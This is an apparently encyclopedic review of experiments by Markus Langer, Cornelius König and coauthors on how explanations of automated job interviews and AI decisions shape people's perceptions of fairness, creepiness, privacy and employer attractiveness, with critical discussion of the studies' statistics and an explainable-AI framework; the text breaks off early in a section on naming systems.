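# Experiments by Markus Langer, Cornelius König and coauthors on how explanations shape reactions to automated decisions

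## Background and the first information experiment, 2015 to 2018

Markus Langer and Cornelius König are work psychologists who, with various coauthors, have run experiments since the mid-2010s on how people respond to explanations of automated decisions. Much of this work concerns hiring, usually automated job interviews, in which software asks the questions, analyses the answers and behaviour, or does both. By 2017, companies such as HireVue in the United States and Precire in Germany were selling such systems. An employer that buys one has to decide what to tell applicants about it, and the experiments measure how that decision affects applicants' opinions of the procedure and the employer.

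König is professor of work and organizational psychology at Saarland University, where he supervised Langer's doctorate. According to his University of Freiburg profile, Langer worked at Saarland from August 2015 to January 2023, moved to Marburg and then Göttingen, and has been a professor in Freiburg since February 2024.

Langer and several of his coauthors also belonged to Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS), a project on explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the workings or outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Its website lists researchers from informatics, law, philosophy and psychology at Saarland University, TU Dortmund University and the University of Bayreuth. Their premise was that a good explanation in one setting may be a poor one in another, so they set out to build a framework that takes context into account. The project database entry for EIS shows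 a planning grant of 149,900 euros from the Volkswagen Foundation for April to December 2019. The foundation paid 1,859,990 euros for the full project between May 2021 and May 2024.

Langer, König and Fitili (2017), in *Information as a double-edged sword*, and Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021), in *Spare me the details*, reported the two interview experiments on information that made the group known. Both teams acknowledge a grant from the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research for a project called EmpaT, and EIS did not fund either experiment. Versions of both papers appear in Langer's doctoral thesis, *Investigating Technologically Advanced Job Interview Approaches* (2018), so the work was under way before EIS had its planning grant.

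A press release by the Universität des Saarlandes, *Psychologen und Informatiker trainieren Bewerber für Interviews* (2015), describes EmpaT as a virtual trainer with which young people could rehearse a job interview. A camera would pick up the applicant's head movements and other social signals, and an animated character would respond to them, for example by moving its head in a similar way. The project started in April 2015 with a budget of 2.1 million euros, 1.5 million of it from the ministry. It ended in March 2018, according to the page *EMPAT* on the website of TriCAT, one of the software firms involved. The project gave the psychologists a working virtual interviewer, which they presented in their experiments as part of a real selection procedure.

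### Why psychologists expected information to help

Applicant reactions are what applicants think and feel about a selection procedure and the organization that uses it. In the handbook chapter *Applicant Reactions to Hiring Procedures*, Truxillo, Bauer and Garcia (2017) credit much of the research on them to a model that Gilliland published in 1993. Gilliland separated the fairness of the outcome (did I get what I deserved?) from the fairness of the process (did they treat me properly?) and listed ten rules for a fair process. Under the four formal rules, the test should relate to the job, give applicants a chance to show what they can do, allow them to challenge the result, and be the same for everyone. Under the three rules on personal treatment, applicants should get respect, two-way communication and proper questions. Under the three on explanation, they should get timely feedback, a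 justification for the decision, and truthful information during the process.

Schuler's theory of social validity, also published in 1993, leads to a similar conclusion, and European researchers have tended to prefer it. It has four conditions: useful information, a chance to take part and show one's abilities, clarity about which procedures the employer uses and how, and adequate feedback. Both theories suggest that explaining a procedure in advance should help. The explanation tells applicants what to expect, which should make the procedure seem fairer and, in turn, improve their opinion of the employer.

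*Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covering 26 samples with 3,481 people. Explanations affected applicants' views of the procedure's fairness and of the hiring organization, their motivation, and their performance on cognitive ability tests. The effects on fairness were larger in real hiring than in the laboratory, and larger for personality tests than for cognitive ability tests.

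This evidence could offer only limited guidance on reactions to automated interviews, for two reasons. First, an explanation may affect attitudes without affecting behaviour. In a study of police candidates reported in the handbook chapter, an explanation changed the candidates' view of fairness but not how many of them later dropped out of training. Second, automated interviews are less familiar than ability tests. Most people can picture an ability test without an explanation, but many would not suspect that software analyses the pauses in their speech, and telling them may raise an issue they had not considered. Langer, König and Fitili nevertheless followed the established theory and predicted that information would improve reactions across the board.

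### How the experiments measure reactions

In the early interview experiments, participants, mostly students, imagine that they have applied for a job and been invited to an interview. The researchers randomly assign each participant to read one version of a text about the procedure. Everyone then watches a video of an interview and fills in a questionnaire. Because assignment is random, differences between the groups' average answers can be attributed to the text, within the limits of sampling error. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that no participant has a job at stake, but point out that giving real applicants different amounts of information would raise ethical problems.

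The questionnaires consist of statements with which participants agree or disagree. Five measures recur:

- Perceived fairness is how fair people rate the procedure, whatever its outcome. One statement reads "I think the interview itself was fair."
- Perceived transparency is how clear people say the procedure is to them. It can differ from the amount they were told, because a long text may confuse and a short one may satisfy.
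- Creepiness has two parts. Emotional creepiness is the uneasy feeling that a new technology or situation evokes ("I had a queasy feeling"), and creepy ambiguity is not knowing how to judge the situation or how to behave in it.
- Privacy concerns cover worry about what companies collect.
- Organizational attractiveness is how appealing the employer seems, including the wish to apply, accept an offer or recommend the company to friends.

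The group developed the creepiness scale itself. Earlier studies had measured creepiness with a single item, which makes it hard to check how reliable the answer is. Langer and König (2018), in *Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)*, wrote 14 statements and reduced them to ten over four studies with 882 American and German participants. In the first study, people watched a scene in which a computer freezes and its owner starts to text a friend for help, but a stranger phones and offers to fix the problem before the message is sent. Roughly as expected of a measure of creepiness, the resulting scores rose with privacy concerns and computer anxiety, and fell with the sense that a situation was transparent and under control.

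The group had reason to look for ways to improve reactions to automated interviews. In *Highly-automated job interviews*, Langer, König and Papathanasiou had 123 participants watch either an automated interview or a videoconference with a human interviewer. Those who watched the automated interview felt less in control and found the situation more ambiguous. They also accepted it less, but this effect appeared only in a statistical path through lower fairness and less human warmth, and the two groups' fairness ratings did not differ significantly when compared directly.

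### The 2018 experiment: a short letter or a detailed one

*Information as a double-edged sword*, which appeared online in 2017 and in the 2018 volume of *Computers in Human Behavior*, tested whether information would soften such reactions and whether people who know computers well react differently. The researchers registered the study in advance and recruited 136 participants. They excluded 13 who had not watched the whole video and three who had paused for more than an hour, leaving 120. Of those, 57 studied computer science or a related subject and 63 studied something else, most often psychology. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned participants to receive low or high information.

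Participants in the low-information condition read that the company was inviting them to an online interview and that a virtual character would conduct it. The high-information group read the same and then six statements about the program:

- It analyses facial expressions and eye contact to recognize nervousness, and tries to calm a nervous applicant.
- It analyses gestures, such as nodding and crossed arms.
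- It analyses the pitch, volume and pauses of the voice, because these can reveal personality traits such as extraversion and so help to assess fit with the job.
- It interprets behaviour as social signals, for example to recognize when an answer is finished and choose a suitable next question.
- It adapts to the applicant, using more gestures with someone who gestures a lot.
- It makes the character smile and nod, because studies had found such characters more likable than "cold" ones.

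In the video, a female virtual character interviews a female applicant. Viewers hear the applicant but see her only as a moving skeleton at the left of the screen. Lights on the right give feedback on her nonverbal behaviour, and a continuous analysis of her smile runs along the bottom. The interviewer asks two questions. When the applicant falters on the second question, the character says it has noticed some nervousness and reassures her. She then recovers and answers. Viewers do not learn whether she gets the job.

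The researchers designed the video so that everyone would notice what the program can do. The low-information group therefore also saw the skeleton, the smile analysis and the remark about nervousness. This matters for the result because the group was fairly aware of the monitoring and lacked only a written account of it and any reason for it.

Participants noticed the difference between the letters. They were asked whether they had learned beforehand what the program could do, and the average answers for the two letters differed by 2.59 standard deviations (Cohen's d, for which 0.5 conventionally counts as medium). The letters affected only some of their opinions. The table gives the averages over both groups of students. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in a rating that the information condition accounts for, after setting aside the other factors in the analysis.

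| Rating | Scale | Low information | High information | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | 1–5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | .25 |
| Perceived transparency | 1–5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | .09 |
| Open treatment | 1–5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | .05 |
| Perceived fairness | 1–5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | .03 |
| Relation to the job | 1–5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | .01 |
| Emotional creepiness | 1–7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | .00 |
| Privacy concerns | 1–7 | 5.3 | 5.2 | .00 |
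| Organizational attractiveness | 1–5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | .00 |

Only the top three differences are statistically significant. People who had read more felt better informed, found the procedure clearer and were more inclined to think nobody was hiding anything from them. Opinions less directly related to being informed differed little between the groups. Although the detailed letter explicitly linked voice analysis to job fit, its readers did not rate the interview as more relevant to the job. Langer and colleagues suggest that applicants "may not believe everything that is told to them", which seems a fair reading.

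Fairness ratings were about 0.3 points higher with information, a difference that narrowly missed significance. With 120 people, the data fit anything from no effect to a gain of around 0.6 points, so they don't rule out an effect on fairness. The averages for emotional creepiness and attractiveness were too close to suggest any difference.

Computer science students knew far more about computers than the other participants (d = 2.42), but rated the interview and the employer similarly. The researchers had expected information to matter less to computer science students because they would already understand such systems. On the one measure where the two groups responded differently, it mattered more to them. Information raised their feeling of being informed by 1.3 points, against 0.65 among the others. Participants could not be randomly assigned to a field of study, and only 28 per cent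 of the computer science group were women, against 76 per cent of the rest. Adding gender to the analysis did not change the conclusions.

### The two edges of the sword

The title *Information as a double-edged sword* is based on a further step, a mediation analysis, which is an attempt to split a treatment's effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. The researchers chose three intermediate variables (feeling informed, open treatment and perceived transparency) because these were the ratings that information had significantly changed.

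The method fits two sets of regressions. One estimates how much information changes each intermediate variable; call this *a*. The other estimates how much organizational attractiveness rises with each intermediate variable when information and the remaining intermediate variables are held constant; call this *b*. The product *a* × *b* is the indirect effect through that variable. Whatever association between information and attractiveness remains in the second regression is the direct effect, and in a linear model the parts add up:

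total effect = direct effect + sum of the indirect effects

Langer and colleagues coded low information as −1 and high information as +1, so the estimates in the *a* column, and the effects calculated from them, are half the difference between the groups.

| Path from information to attractiveness | *a* | *b* | *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through feeling informed | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.080 |
| Through open treatment | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.057 |
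| Through perceived transparency | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Sum of indirect effects | | | 0.14 |
| Direct effect | | | −0.15 |
| Total effect | | | −0.01 |

The paper also reports the total indirect effect in standardized units, as 0.22. Perceived transparency contributes almost nothing. Information made the interview seem clearer, but clarity has no further connection with liking the employer once the model includes feeling informed and open treatment.

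Langer and colleagues suggested that two processes explain the opposing results. Applicants appreciate candour, which makes the company more attractive to them, but the technical details make it less attractive by intimidating them or making them sceptical, for instance about whether anyone can infer job performance from speech. A reviewer of the paper suggested a variant of this explanation, in which the letter said enough to raise doubts but too little to settle them. The researchers therefore advise organizations to consider carefully what information they give applicants, since it may make the employer less attractive.

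The advice goes further than the group comparison supports. Applicants were randomly assigned to the letters, so the total effect is the trustworthy number, and it is practically zero. On average, applicants who read the detailed letter found the company as attractive as those who read the short one did. This result gives employers no reason to expect that informing applicants will make the company more or less attractive.

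The negative direct effect is weaker evidence because the researchers randomized the letter but only measured the intermediate variables. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains that random assignment lets researchers estimate the treatment's effects on the intermediate variable and on the outcome, but not the intermediate variable's effect on the outcome. Participants were not randomly assigned to feel openly treated, and those who did may have differed from the others in many ways.

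If some participants are well disposed towards new technology or companies in general, they will give high marks for both open treatment and attractiveness in the same questionnaire. The two ratings will then be correlated even if feeling openly treated does nothing to make a company attractive, and the regression estimate of *b* will be too large. *Bias and sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders in linear structural equation models (2021)* shows that an unmeasured common cause of this kind distorts both the indirect and the direct effect. It can even produce an indirect effect where none exists.

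In this experiment, the distortion would make the direct effect look too negative. The total effect is fixed at about −0.01, so any overestimate of the positive indirect effect lowers the direct effect by the same amount. If the true values of *b* were half the estimates, the indirect effect would be 0.07 and the direct effect about −0.08. If they were zero, the direct effect would equal the total and the harmful process would disappear. The published direct effect is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.27 to −0.03.

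The direct effect also includes every influence the model leaves out, so its size depends on which variables the researchers included. They left out fairness, for example, because it had narrowly missed significance. The questionnaire did not measure intimidation or doubt about the technology itself, so applicants' scepticism is a plausible guess about what explains the direct effect. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, warn that some of these difficulties persist even when researchers manipulate the intermediate variable experimentally. A stronger test of the harmful process would change the content of the letter, which is the suspected cause, and see whether attractiveness falls.

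The detailed letter of 2018 could not provide that test, because it mixed process information with process justification. Process information describes what the system does and which data it analyses (eye contact, gestures, pitch). Process justification gives the reasons for using the system, such as its value for judging fit with the job. The two-sentence statement about the voice contained both. Langer and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed that later studies examine the two separately. Until someone did, it remained possible that the descriptions had put applicants off and the reasons had won them back, so that the two effects cancelled out in the average.

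## "Spare Me the Details": what is analysed or why it is used, 2018 to 2021

The researchers split the detailed letter from the 2018 experiment to separate its two kinds of content. One version gave only process information, another gave only process justification, and a third gave both. A fourth group of participants read just the short invitation. All participants then watched the video from the 2018 experiment. If the effects of the two kinds of content had cancelled out in 2018, process information alone should worsen reactions and justification alone should improve them.

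### One experiment, two write-ups

Langer first reported the experiment as Study 5 of his 2018 thesis, in a manuscript written with König and Viviane Hähne. The journal article followed in 2021 with three more authors, Kevin Baum, Daniel Oster and Timo Speith, from Saarland's philosophy and computer science departments.

The article and Langer's thesis report the same data. Both method sections describe 142 recruits, the same 18 exclusions and a final sample of 124 German students with an average age of 23.36, of whom 75 per cent were women and 70 studied psychology. The group averages match to two decimal places. The article is therefore not a replication of the thesis study, and its data were complete by July 2018, when Langer defended the thesis.

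The hypotheses and the analysis did change. The thesis contained seven predictions about applicant reactions, all tested as interactions, meaning whether the effect of one kind of content depends on the presence of the other. None was supported. In the article, Langer and colleagues treated the four letters as separate groups and compared particular groups, and the results supported two of seven predictions. These comparisons suit the predictions better, because a prediction such as "Justification alone will seem fairer than the letters with process information" is about specific groups, and an interaction test does not address it directly.

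The thesis already included the fairness prediction that was supported in 2021. It did not include the supported privacy prediction, that process information alone would cause the most concern; the prediction there was that both groups with justification would worry less. The article reports that a different privacy prediction, which failed, was not preregistered and was added during revision. Unless the thesis left out a prediction that the group had preregistered, the privacy result describes a pattern in data the researchers had already seen, and it deserves less weight than the fairness result.

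The thesis cites a registration on the Open Science Framework, and the article cites one on AsPredicted. Both may contain the same plan, since Langer and colleagues registered their comparison of automated and videoconference interviews on both sites.

### The four letters

The design is a 2 × 2: process information or none, crossed with process justification or none. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the letters, and each group had 31 members after exclusions. The treatment of the voice shows how the letters differed:

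- **Neither:** the company invites the applicant to an online interview with a virtual character. The letter does not mention the voice.
- **Process information only:** the program can analyse speech and voice, for instance pitch, volume and pauses.
- **Process justification only:** the program can infer traits such as extraversion and openness, which can help to judge whether the applicant fits the job.
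- **Both:** the program can analyse pitch, volume and pauses because these help to infer such traits and so to judge fit with the job.

The letter with justification alone also includes an assurance that the program will treat applicants positively, try to calm them and adapt to their behaviour. The letter with process information alone does not, so any advantage of justification could come partly from a friendlier tone.

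As in 2018, the video showed the monitoring to everyone, so even the short-letter group knew more than an applicant whose employer says nothing.

The researchers excluded eight people who had spent less than ten seconds on a longer letter, but could not apply that rule to the short letter. Some inattentive readers may therefore have remained in the short-letter group.

Participants noticed what the letter contained. Those who had read process information were much more likely to say that the letter explained what the program analyses (d = 1.41), and those who had read a justification were much more likely to say that it explained why the company uses the program. The article reports d = 1.57 for the second effect, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.8, which is still large.

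### What the researchers expected

Most earlier research suggested that explanations help, but one experiment had found that detail can cancel the benefit. LaHuis, Perreault and Ferguson (2003), in *The Effects of Legitimizing Explanations on Applicants’ Perceptions of Fairness*, asked 157 undergraduates to act as applicants and take a cognitive ability test and a personality test. A general explanation of why an employer uses the ability test made it seem fairer, but a specific one did not. Beliefs that the test's content was relevant and that its scores predicted performance mediated this effect. Explanations made no difference for the personality test.

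According to Langer and colleagues, the general explanation briefly stated that the test was relevant to the job, while the specific one described how that relevance had been established. Because both versions were justifications, the result bears on how much detail a justification should contain, and only indirectly on whether employers should describe the data they collect. Langer and colleagues nevertheless drew on it to suggest that applicants may think "tell me why we are doing this but spare me the details".

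They applied this idea to only some reactions. They expected justification alone to do best on fairness and privacy. But they expected the fullest letter to make the interview seem clearest and least creepy, because information reduces uncertainty. The table lists the article's predictions about reactions.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of content make the procedure clearer than the other letters do | Opposite direction, not significant (d = 0.33) |
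| The short letter makes it less fair than the others do | No difference (d = 0.02) |
| Justification alone makes it fairer than the two letters with process information do | Supported (d = 0.49) |
| The short letter makes it creepier than the others do | Opposite direction, not significant (d = 0.14) |
| Both kinds of content make it less creepy than the other letters do | Opposite direction, not significant (d = 0.26) |
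| Process information alone raises more privacy concerns than the other letters do | Supported (d = 0.45) |
| Justification alone raises fewer privacy concerns than the other letters do | Expected direction, not significant (d = 0.25) |

The researchers also expected the three longer letters to raise organizational attractiveness indirectly, by improving reactions, and to lower it directly, as the 2018 mediation analysis had suggested. They found neither effect.

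### What the letters changed

| Average rating | Scale | Neither | Process information only | Justification only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness | 1–5 | 2.72 | 2.31 | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| Emotional creepiness | 1–7 | 3.37 | 4.08 | 3.00 | 3.83 |
| Privacy concerns | 1–7 | 4.38 | 5.07 | 4.49 | 4.85 |
| Perceived transparency | 1–5 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 2.97 | 2.71 |
| Organizational attractiveness | 1–5 | 2.95 | 2.63 | 3.06 | 2.99 |

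The supported fairness contrast compares the rating of 3.00 for justification alone with 2.56, the average of the two groups that read process information. Most of the gap comes from the low rating for process information alone. People whose letter combined both kinds of information rated fairness only 0.19 points lower than people who read the justification alone, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 points lower to 0.26 points higher. The experiment therefore does not establish that adding technical details to a justification makes an interview seem less fair.

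Privacy concerns followed a similar pattern and were highest after process information alone, at 5.07, against an average of 4.57 in the other three groups. But they were nearly as high after the combined letter, at 4.85, so it is unclear how much giving reasons reduces the concern that descriptions raise.

The clearest effect was on emotional creepiness. Process information raised it by 0.71 points when given alone and by 0.83 points when given with a justification, an average effect of about d = 0.7, so the justification did not remove the unease. This result supports sparing applicants the details more strongly than the fairness result does, although the researchers had predicted the opposite effect. Creepy ambiguity hardly varied, with averages between 3.93 and 4.32, so the descriptions seem to have made people uneasy without confusing them more.

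### The path through fairness

The article also reports a mediation analysis of why process information alone made the employer less attractive than the letters with justification did. The two groups that read a justification rated fairness 0.59 points higher. Across the whole model, each additional point of fairness went with 0.32 more points of attractiveness. The indirect effect is the product:

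0.59 × 0.32 ≈ 0.19

The estimated effect through fairness has a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37. It accounts for about half of the total difference in attractiveness between these groups, which was 0.40 points. As in 2018, only the total difference rests on random assignment, so the estimate of fairness's share is less reliable.

The analysis was less suited to testing whether the opposing effects of 2018 would recur. For this test, the researchers compared the short letter with the average of the three longer ones, and so recombined the contents they had separated. Fairness was 2.72 after the short letter and averaged 2.71 after the longer ones, because a low score for process information offset a high one for justification.

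### Was any letter better than saying nothing?

The next table compares each explanation with the short invitation, which is the comparison employers need when deciding whether to explain a system. It gives the differences with 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the means and standard deviations in the article.

| Difference from the short letter | Process information only | Justification only | Both |
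|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness | −0.41 (−0.87 to 0.05) | 0.28 (−0.18 to 0.74) | 0.09 (−0.37 to 0.55) |
| Emotional creepiness | 0.71 (0.17 to 1.25) | −0.37 (−0.91 to 0.17) | 0.46 (−0.08 to 1.00) |
| Privacy concerns | 0.69 (0.12 to 1.26) | 0.11 (−0.46 to 0.68) | 0.47 (−0.10 to 1.04) |
| Perceived transparency | 0.24 (−0.14 to 0.62) | 0.13 (−0.25 to 0.51) | −0.13 (−0.51 to 0.25) |
| Organizational attractiveness | −0.32 (−0.62 to −0.02) | 0.11 (−0.19 to 0.41) | 0.04 (−0.26 to 0.34) |

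Process information alone looks harmful. Participants who read only this felt more uneasy, worried more about privacy and found the employer less attractive than those who had read almost nothing. The 2018 experiment lacked this kind of evidence, in which attractiveness fell when the content of the letter changed. The evidence is still tentative, because the interval for attractiveness barely excludes zero and none of the differences in the table would be significant after a standard correction for fifteen comparisons. The effect on creepiness is more secure, since it is also strongly significant when all 62 readers of process information are compared with the other 62 participants.

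Justification worked better than process information, but the experiment did not show that it worked better than no explanation. Compared with no explanation, the data are consistent with anything from a small loss in fairness to a gain of 0.7 points. The combined letter was the closest equivalent to the detailed letter of 2018, and attractiveness after it was again almost the same as after the short invitation.

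Langer and colleagues conclude that limited information "may not be detrimental" and suggest that employers might sometimes do well to hold information back. But withholding information may have a moderate negative effect that this experiment was too small to detect. With 31 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about d = 0.7, but only roughly a one in three chance at d = 0.4. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, considers 0.4 a good first estimate of the smallest effect worth studying in psychology, and detecting it reliably takes about 100 people per group. The researchers had planned their sample around an interaction across several ratings at once, which requires 125 people in total.

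The questionnaire was also better suited to detecting the drawbacks of information than its benefits. In 2018, the detailed letter made people feel better informed and more openly treated. The later experiment measured neither reaction, so participants had fewer ways to show that they appreciated the employer's openness.

### The missing gain in transparency

The 2018 letter had raised perceived transparency by about half a point. In the new experiment, readers of the combined letter gave the lowest transparency rating, 2.71, although the authors had predicted that this letter would seem clearest. They describe the difference from the other groups as "trending toward significance" at p = .06. That value fits a one-tailed test, which is meant to count only differences in the predicted direction. This difference ran the other way, so a two-tailed test is appropriate, and it gives a p-value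 of about .11.

The trend is therefore weak, but there is stronger evidence that the earlier gain was absent, since the interval for the combined letter extends only to a gain of 0.25 points over the short one. The change of sample does not explain this absence either, because the half of the 2018 participants who did not study computer science gained just as much in perceived transparency as the half who did.

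The way transparency was measured may be part of the reason. The scale has two statements, "The online interview was transparent" and "It is obvious what the online interview is measuring". Answers to the two were less consistent than in 2018, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1) of .60, compared with .77. The article reports the .60 without discussing it, but in his thesis Langer lists it as a limitation and suggests that participants may not have known whether to rate the video, the letter or the whole situation.

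### A check of the printed statistics

Before comparing particular groups, the researchers tested all five reactions together. Such a test produces Wilks's lambda (λ), roughly the share of variation in the combined ratings that a factor leaves unexplained. With five ratings and this sample, lambda converts exactly into the F statistic from which the p-value comes:

F = (1 − λ) / λ × 116 / 5

For process information, λ is 0.84, so F should be about 4.4, but the article prints 2.33. For the interaction, λ is 0.96, so F should be about 1.0, but the article prints 1.93. The printed p-values (< .01 for process information and .43 for the interaction) fit the recalculated F values. The article also prints 1.93 for process justification, where it is correct to within rounding, so its use for the interaction is probably a copying error.

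There is another error in the correlation table, which shows privacy concerns falling with process information, although the group averages show them rising. Neither error affects the conclusions, but the group averages are a better starting point for anyone reusing the numbers.

### Three explanations that remain untested

Langer and colleagues use fairness theory to explain the advantage of justification over description. According to the theory, people judge a situation by imagining whether it could and should have been different. A good reason for using the program may stop applicants from concluding that the company should have done something else. The theory has some support elsewhere. In *To justify or excuse?*, Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003) used it to predict the effects of explanations and found, across 54 samples, that explanations strongly affected perceived justice and people's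 responses.

*Improving applicants' reactions to rejection letters* compared explanations that addressed three questions a rejected applicant might ask. Some described the qualifications of the successful candidate (would I have got the job?), some defended the selection process (should they have done it differently?), and some cited outside conditions such as those behind a hiring freeze (could they have hired me?). The paper reported strong support for the "would" and "could" explanations. By contrast, the letters in the interview experiment mainly addressed the "should" question, and they came before any decision.

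The second explanation concerns unfamiliar technical detail. People who have read nothing about voice analysis may assume that the tool works, since otherwise the company would not use it. A description gives them something to doubt and perhaps a new worry about privacy. "Spare Me the Details" suggests a third explanation, information overload, as a reason why the longest letter seemed least clear.

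All three are plausible, but the questionnaire did not measure imagined alternatives, doubts about the technology or feeling overwhelmed. It also omitted the 2018 questions about relevance to the job, so it could not test whether, as LaHuis and colleagues had found, an explanation makes a procedure seem fairer by making it seem valid. Langer and colleagues propose asking participants to think aloud, which might reveal what worries a description raises.

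"Spare Me the Details" names two main limitations. First, participants watched someone else's interview, and people might react differently to their own. The paper cites research in which laboratory and field results agreed better than many assume, but still calls for studies in which people interact with the system. Second, the study tested only one tool, which unusually had an interviewer that talked and smiled. People might react differently to software that silently scores a recorded video, and half of the justification letter, with its promises to calm the applicant and ask suitable follow-up questions, would not apply to such software.

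## Explanations of decisions and of AI advice, 2021 to 2026

In the interview experiments, applicants received the letters before being judged. From 2021, the group also studied explanations of decisions already made, and later studied explanations for professionals who receive advice from an AI system but decide for themselves. For applicants and employees, researchers can measure success by asking whether they feel fairly treated. For professionals, the measure is performance. Researchers can check, without asking for a doctor's opinion, whether the doctor reaches the right diagnosis in reasonable time when using AI advice.

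### A refused vacation request

In *What to expect from opening up ‘black boxes’?*, Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021) asked 209 healthcare professionals to imagine that either a person or an automated system had turned down their vacation request. Participants received no explanation, one that appealed to equality (everyone should get the same share), or one that appealed to equity (shares should reflect what each person contributes), which made six groups in all. In a later conference talk, *The Role of XAI in the Comparison of Human and Automated Agents*, Schlicker and Langer describe the study as preregistered and fully randomized.

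The study drew on four kinds of justice that organizational psychologists distinguish. Distributive justice concerns the outcome, procedural justice concerns how the decision was made, and interpersonal justice concerns respectful treatment. Informational justice is the feeling of having received an adequate and candid explanation.

Participants rated interpersonal justice higher and felt they had more of a say when a person made the decision. They considered the automated system more consistent. Schlicker and colleagues report that explanations from a person raised ratings of informational justice, but explanations from the automated system did not change them.

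The results for the groups without an explanation help to make sense of this, because withholding an explanation lowered informational justice only when the decision-maker was human. A person's explanation may therefore have fixed a problem that participants did not see when a system gave no explanation. Perhaps people expect a manager to give reasons and feel slighted by a bare refusal, but don't expect reasons from software. Fairness theory, which the researchers had used to interpret "Spare Me the Details", would suggest something similar, since a manager could and should have said more.

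The measure may also suit managers better than machines. It is not obvious what candour would mean in a scheduling program, and people asked to rate it may give a middling answer whatever they have read. If expectations are the cause, the result could change as people get used to systems that give explanations. The explanations may have helped in ways the ratings did not capture if the cause is the measure.

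The groups were also small, with about 35 people in each if participants were split evenly. For either decision-maker, comparing the 35 people who got no explanation with the 70 who got one has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of the system's explanations. Showing that explanations help more when they come from a person is harder still, because it means comparing two differences. These would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations apart to give the same chance of detection.

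Schlicker and colleagues discuss whether theories of justice between people apply to automated systems. Their results suggest that the theories remain useful for deciding what to measure but are less reliable for predicting what will help. Gilliland's rules treat consistency, two-way communication and explanation as parts of one fair process. In this experiment the system did well on consistency and badly on voice, and explaining the decision did not measurably improve reactions to it. An employer therefore can't assume that an explanation that works when a manager gives it will also work when software does. The experiment did not test an arrangement that employers might well choose, in which the system decides and a manager explains.

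In a second part, participants acted as decision-makers who could delegate a decision to an automated system. Those who delegated an unpleasant decision often placed the responsibility outside themselves, and they responded differently when the person affected asked for a rationale. This analysis was exploratory, and because participants chose whether to delegate, those who did may already have been less willing to justify themselves. If delegation does have this effect, automating a decision could also worsen the explanations people get from the humans involved.

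### Where an explanation can fail

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general model of how explanations are supposed to work. The Explainable Intelligent Systems project (EIS, 2021) announced it as a collaborative paper. The Volkswagen Foundation funded the work through EIS, and the German Research Foundation (DFG) and the European Research Council also funded it.

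The model starts from the aims that people want explainable systems to achieve. Langer and colleagues found more than 100 publications that call for explainable systems for such reasons, and listed 29 aims, including acceptance, fairness, safety and trust. Most of the publications only asserted that explanations would help. The researchers assigned the aims to five classes of stakeholder: users, developers, regulators, deployers (who decide where to use a system) and affected parties, such as job applicants and patients.

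An explanation then has to pass through three steps:

1. A method produces information about the system. Developers can build a system simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree, or apply a procedure that extracts information from an opaque one. A human expert can also do the explaining.
2. The information may help a particular person to understand the system. Whether it does depends on its content and format, on what the person already knows, and on circumstances such as time pressure and workload.
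3. Understanding may satisfy the person's aim. This depends on what is at stake, for instance, and on whether the outcome was favourable.

If the aim remains unsatisfied, designers can work back through the steps to find out why.

Langer and colleagues divide the last step further. An aim is satisfied in the epistemic sense when people can tell whether the system has the property they want, and in the substantial sense when the system has it. An explanation may let a regulator see that a system discriminates, but it does not make the system fair. When the aim is trust, an explanation can help in the epistemic sense and hurt in the substantial one, because a user who learns when a system tends to fail can better judge how far to trust it but may trust it less.

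The table applies the three steps to explanations for people affected by a decision. The remedies follow from the model.

| Step that fails | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Method to information | A rejected applicant wants to know the reason for that rejection, but the method describes only how the system works in general | Choose another method |
| Information to understanding | The applicant gets the reason in terms that only a developer can follow | Rewrite the explanation |
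| Understanding to aim | The applicant understands the reason and finds it unfair | Change the system or the way the employer uses it |

The interview experiments cannot separate the last two failures. The descriptions made readers uneasy, but the researchers asked only how clear the procedure seemed and did not test what readers had understood. A better letter from the employer would help if readers misunderstood the voice analysis, but not if they understood it and disliked it. Langer and colleagues mention ways to test understanding, such as asking people to explain what information a system uses or to predict its output for a given person.

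In the vacation experiment, both decision-makers gave the same kinds of reason, so the difference in informational justice must have arisen after the first step. Explanations should also have had a good chance of affecting reactions to a refusal. Langer and colleagues cite a study by Kizilcec in which explanatory information affected perceived fairness only when the outcome violated people's expectations.

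The model also allows for conflicts between aims. As an example, Langer and colleagues cite one of their own experiments, in which more information about an automated selection system raised perceived transparency but reduced acceptance. This appears to be the 2018 interview experiment, since "Spare Me the Details" found no significant gain in transparency. If so, the example overstates the result, because the detailed letter in that experiment did not make the employer less attractive on average.

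The model is hard to test as a theory. Its authors say that nobody can anticipate all the influences of context without knowing the concrete situation, so almost any result can be attributed to context afterwards. The model works better as a checklist for finding faults. Its most definite claim is that understanding is crucial for satisfying people's aims in general. This claim needs qualifying when the aim is acceptance or trust, because people's ratings of both can change even when they have learned nothing about how a system works.

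### Changing only the name

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) report two experiments in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* that varied the word used for the system. They presented the experiments at the 2022 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The Volkswagen Foundation funded the work through EIS, alongside the German Research Foundation and the research ministry's Ophthalmo-AI project.

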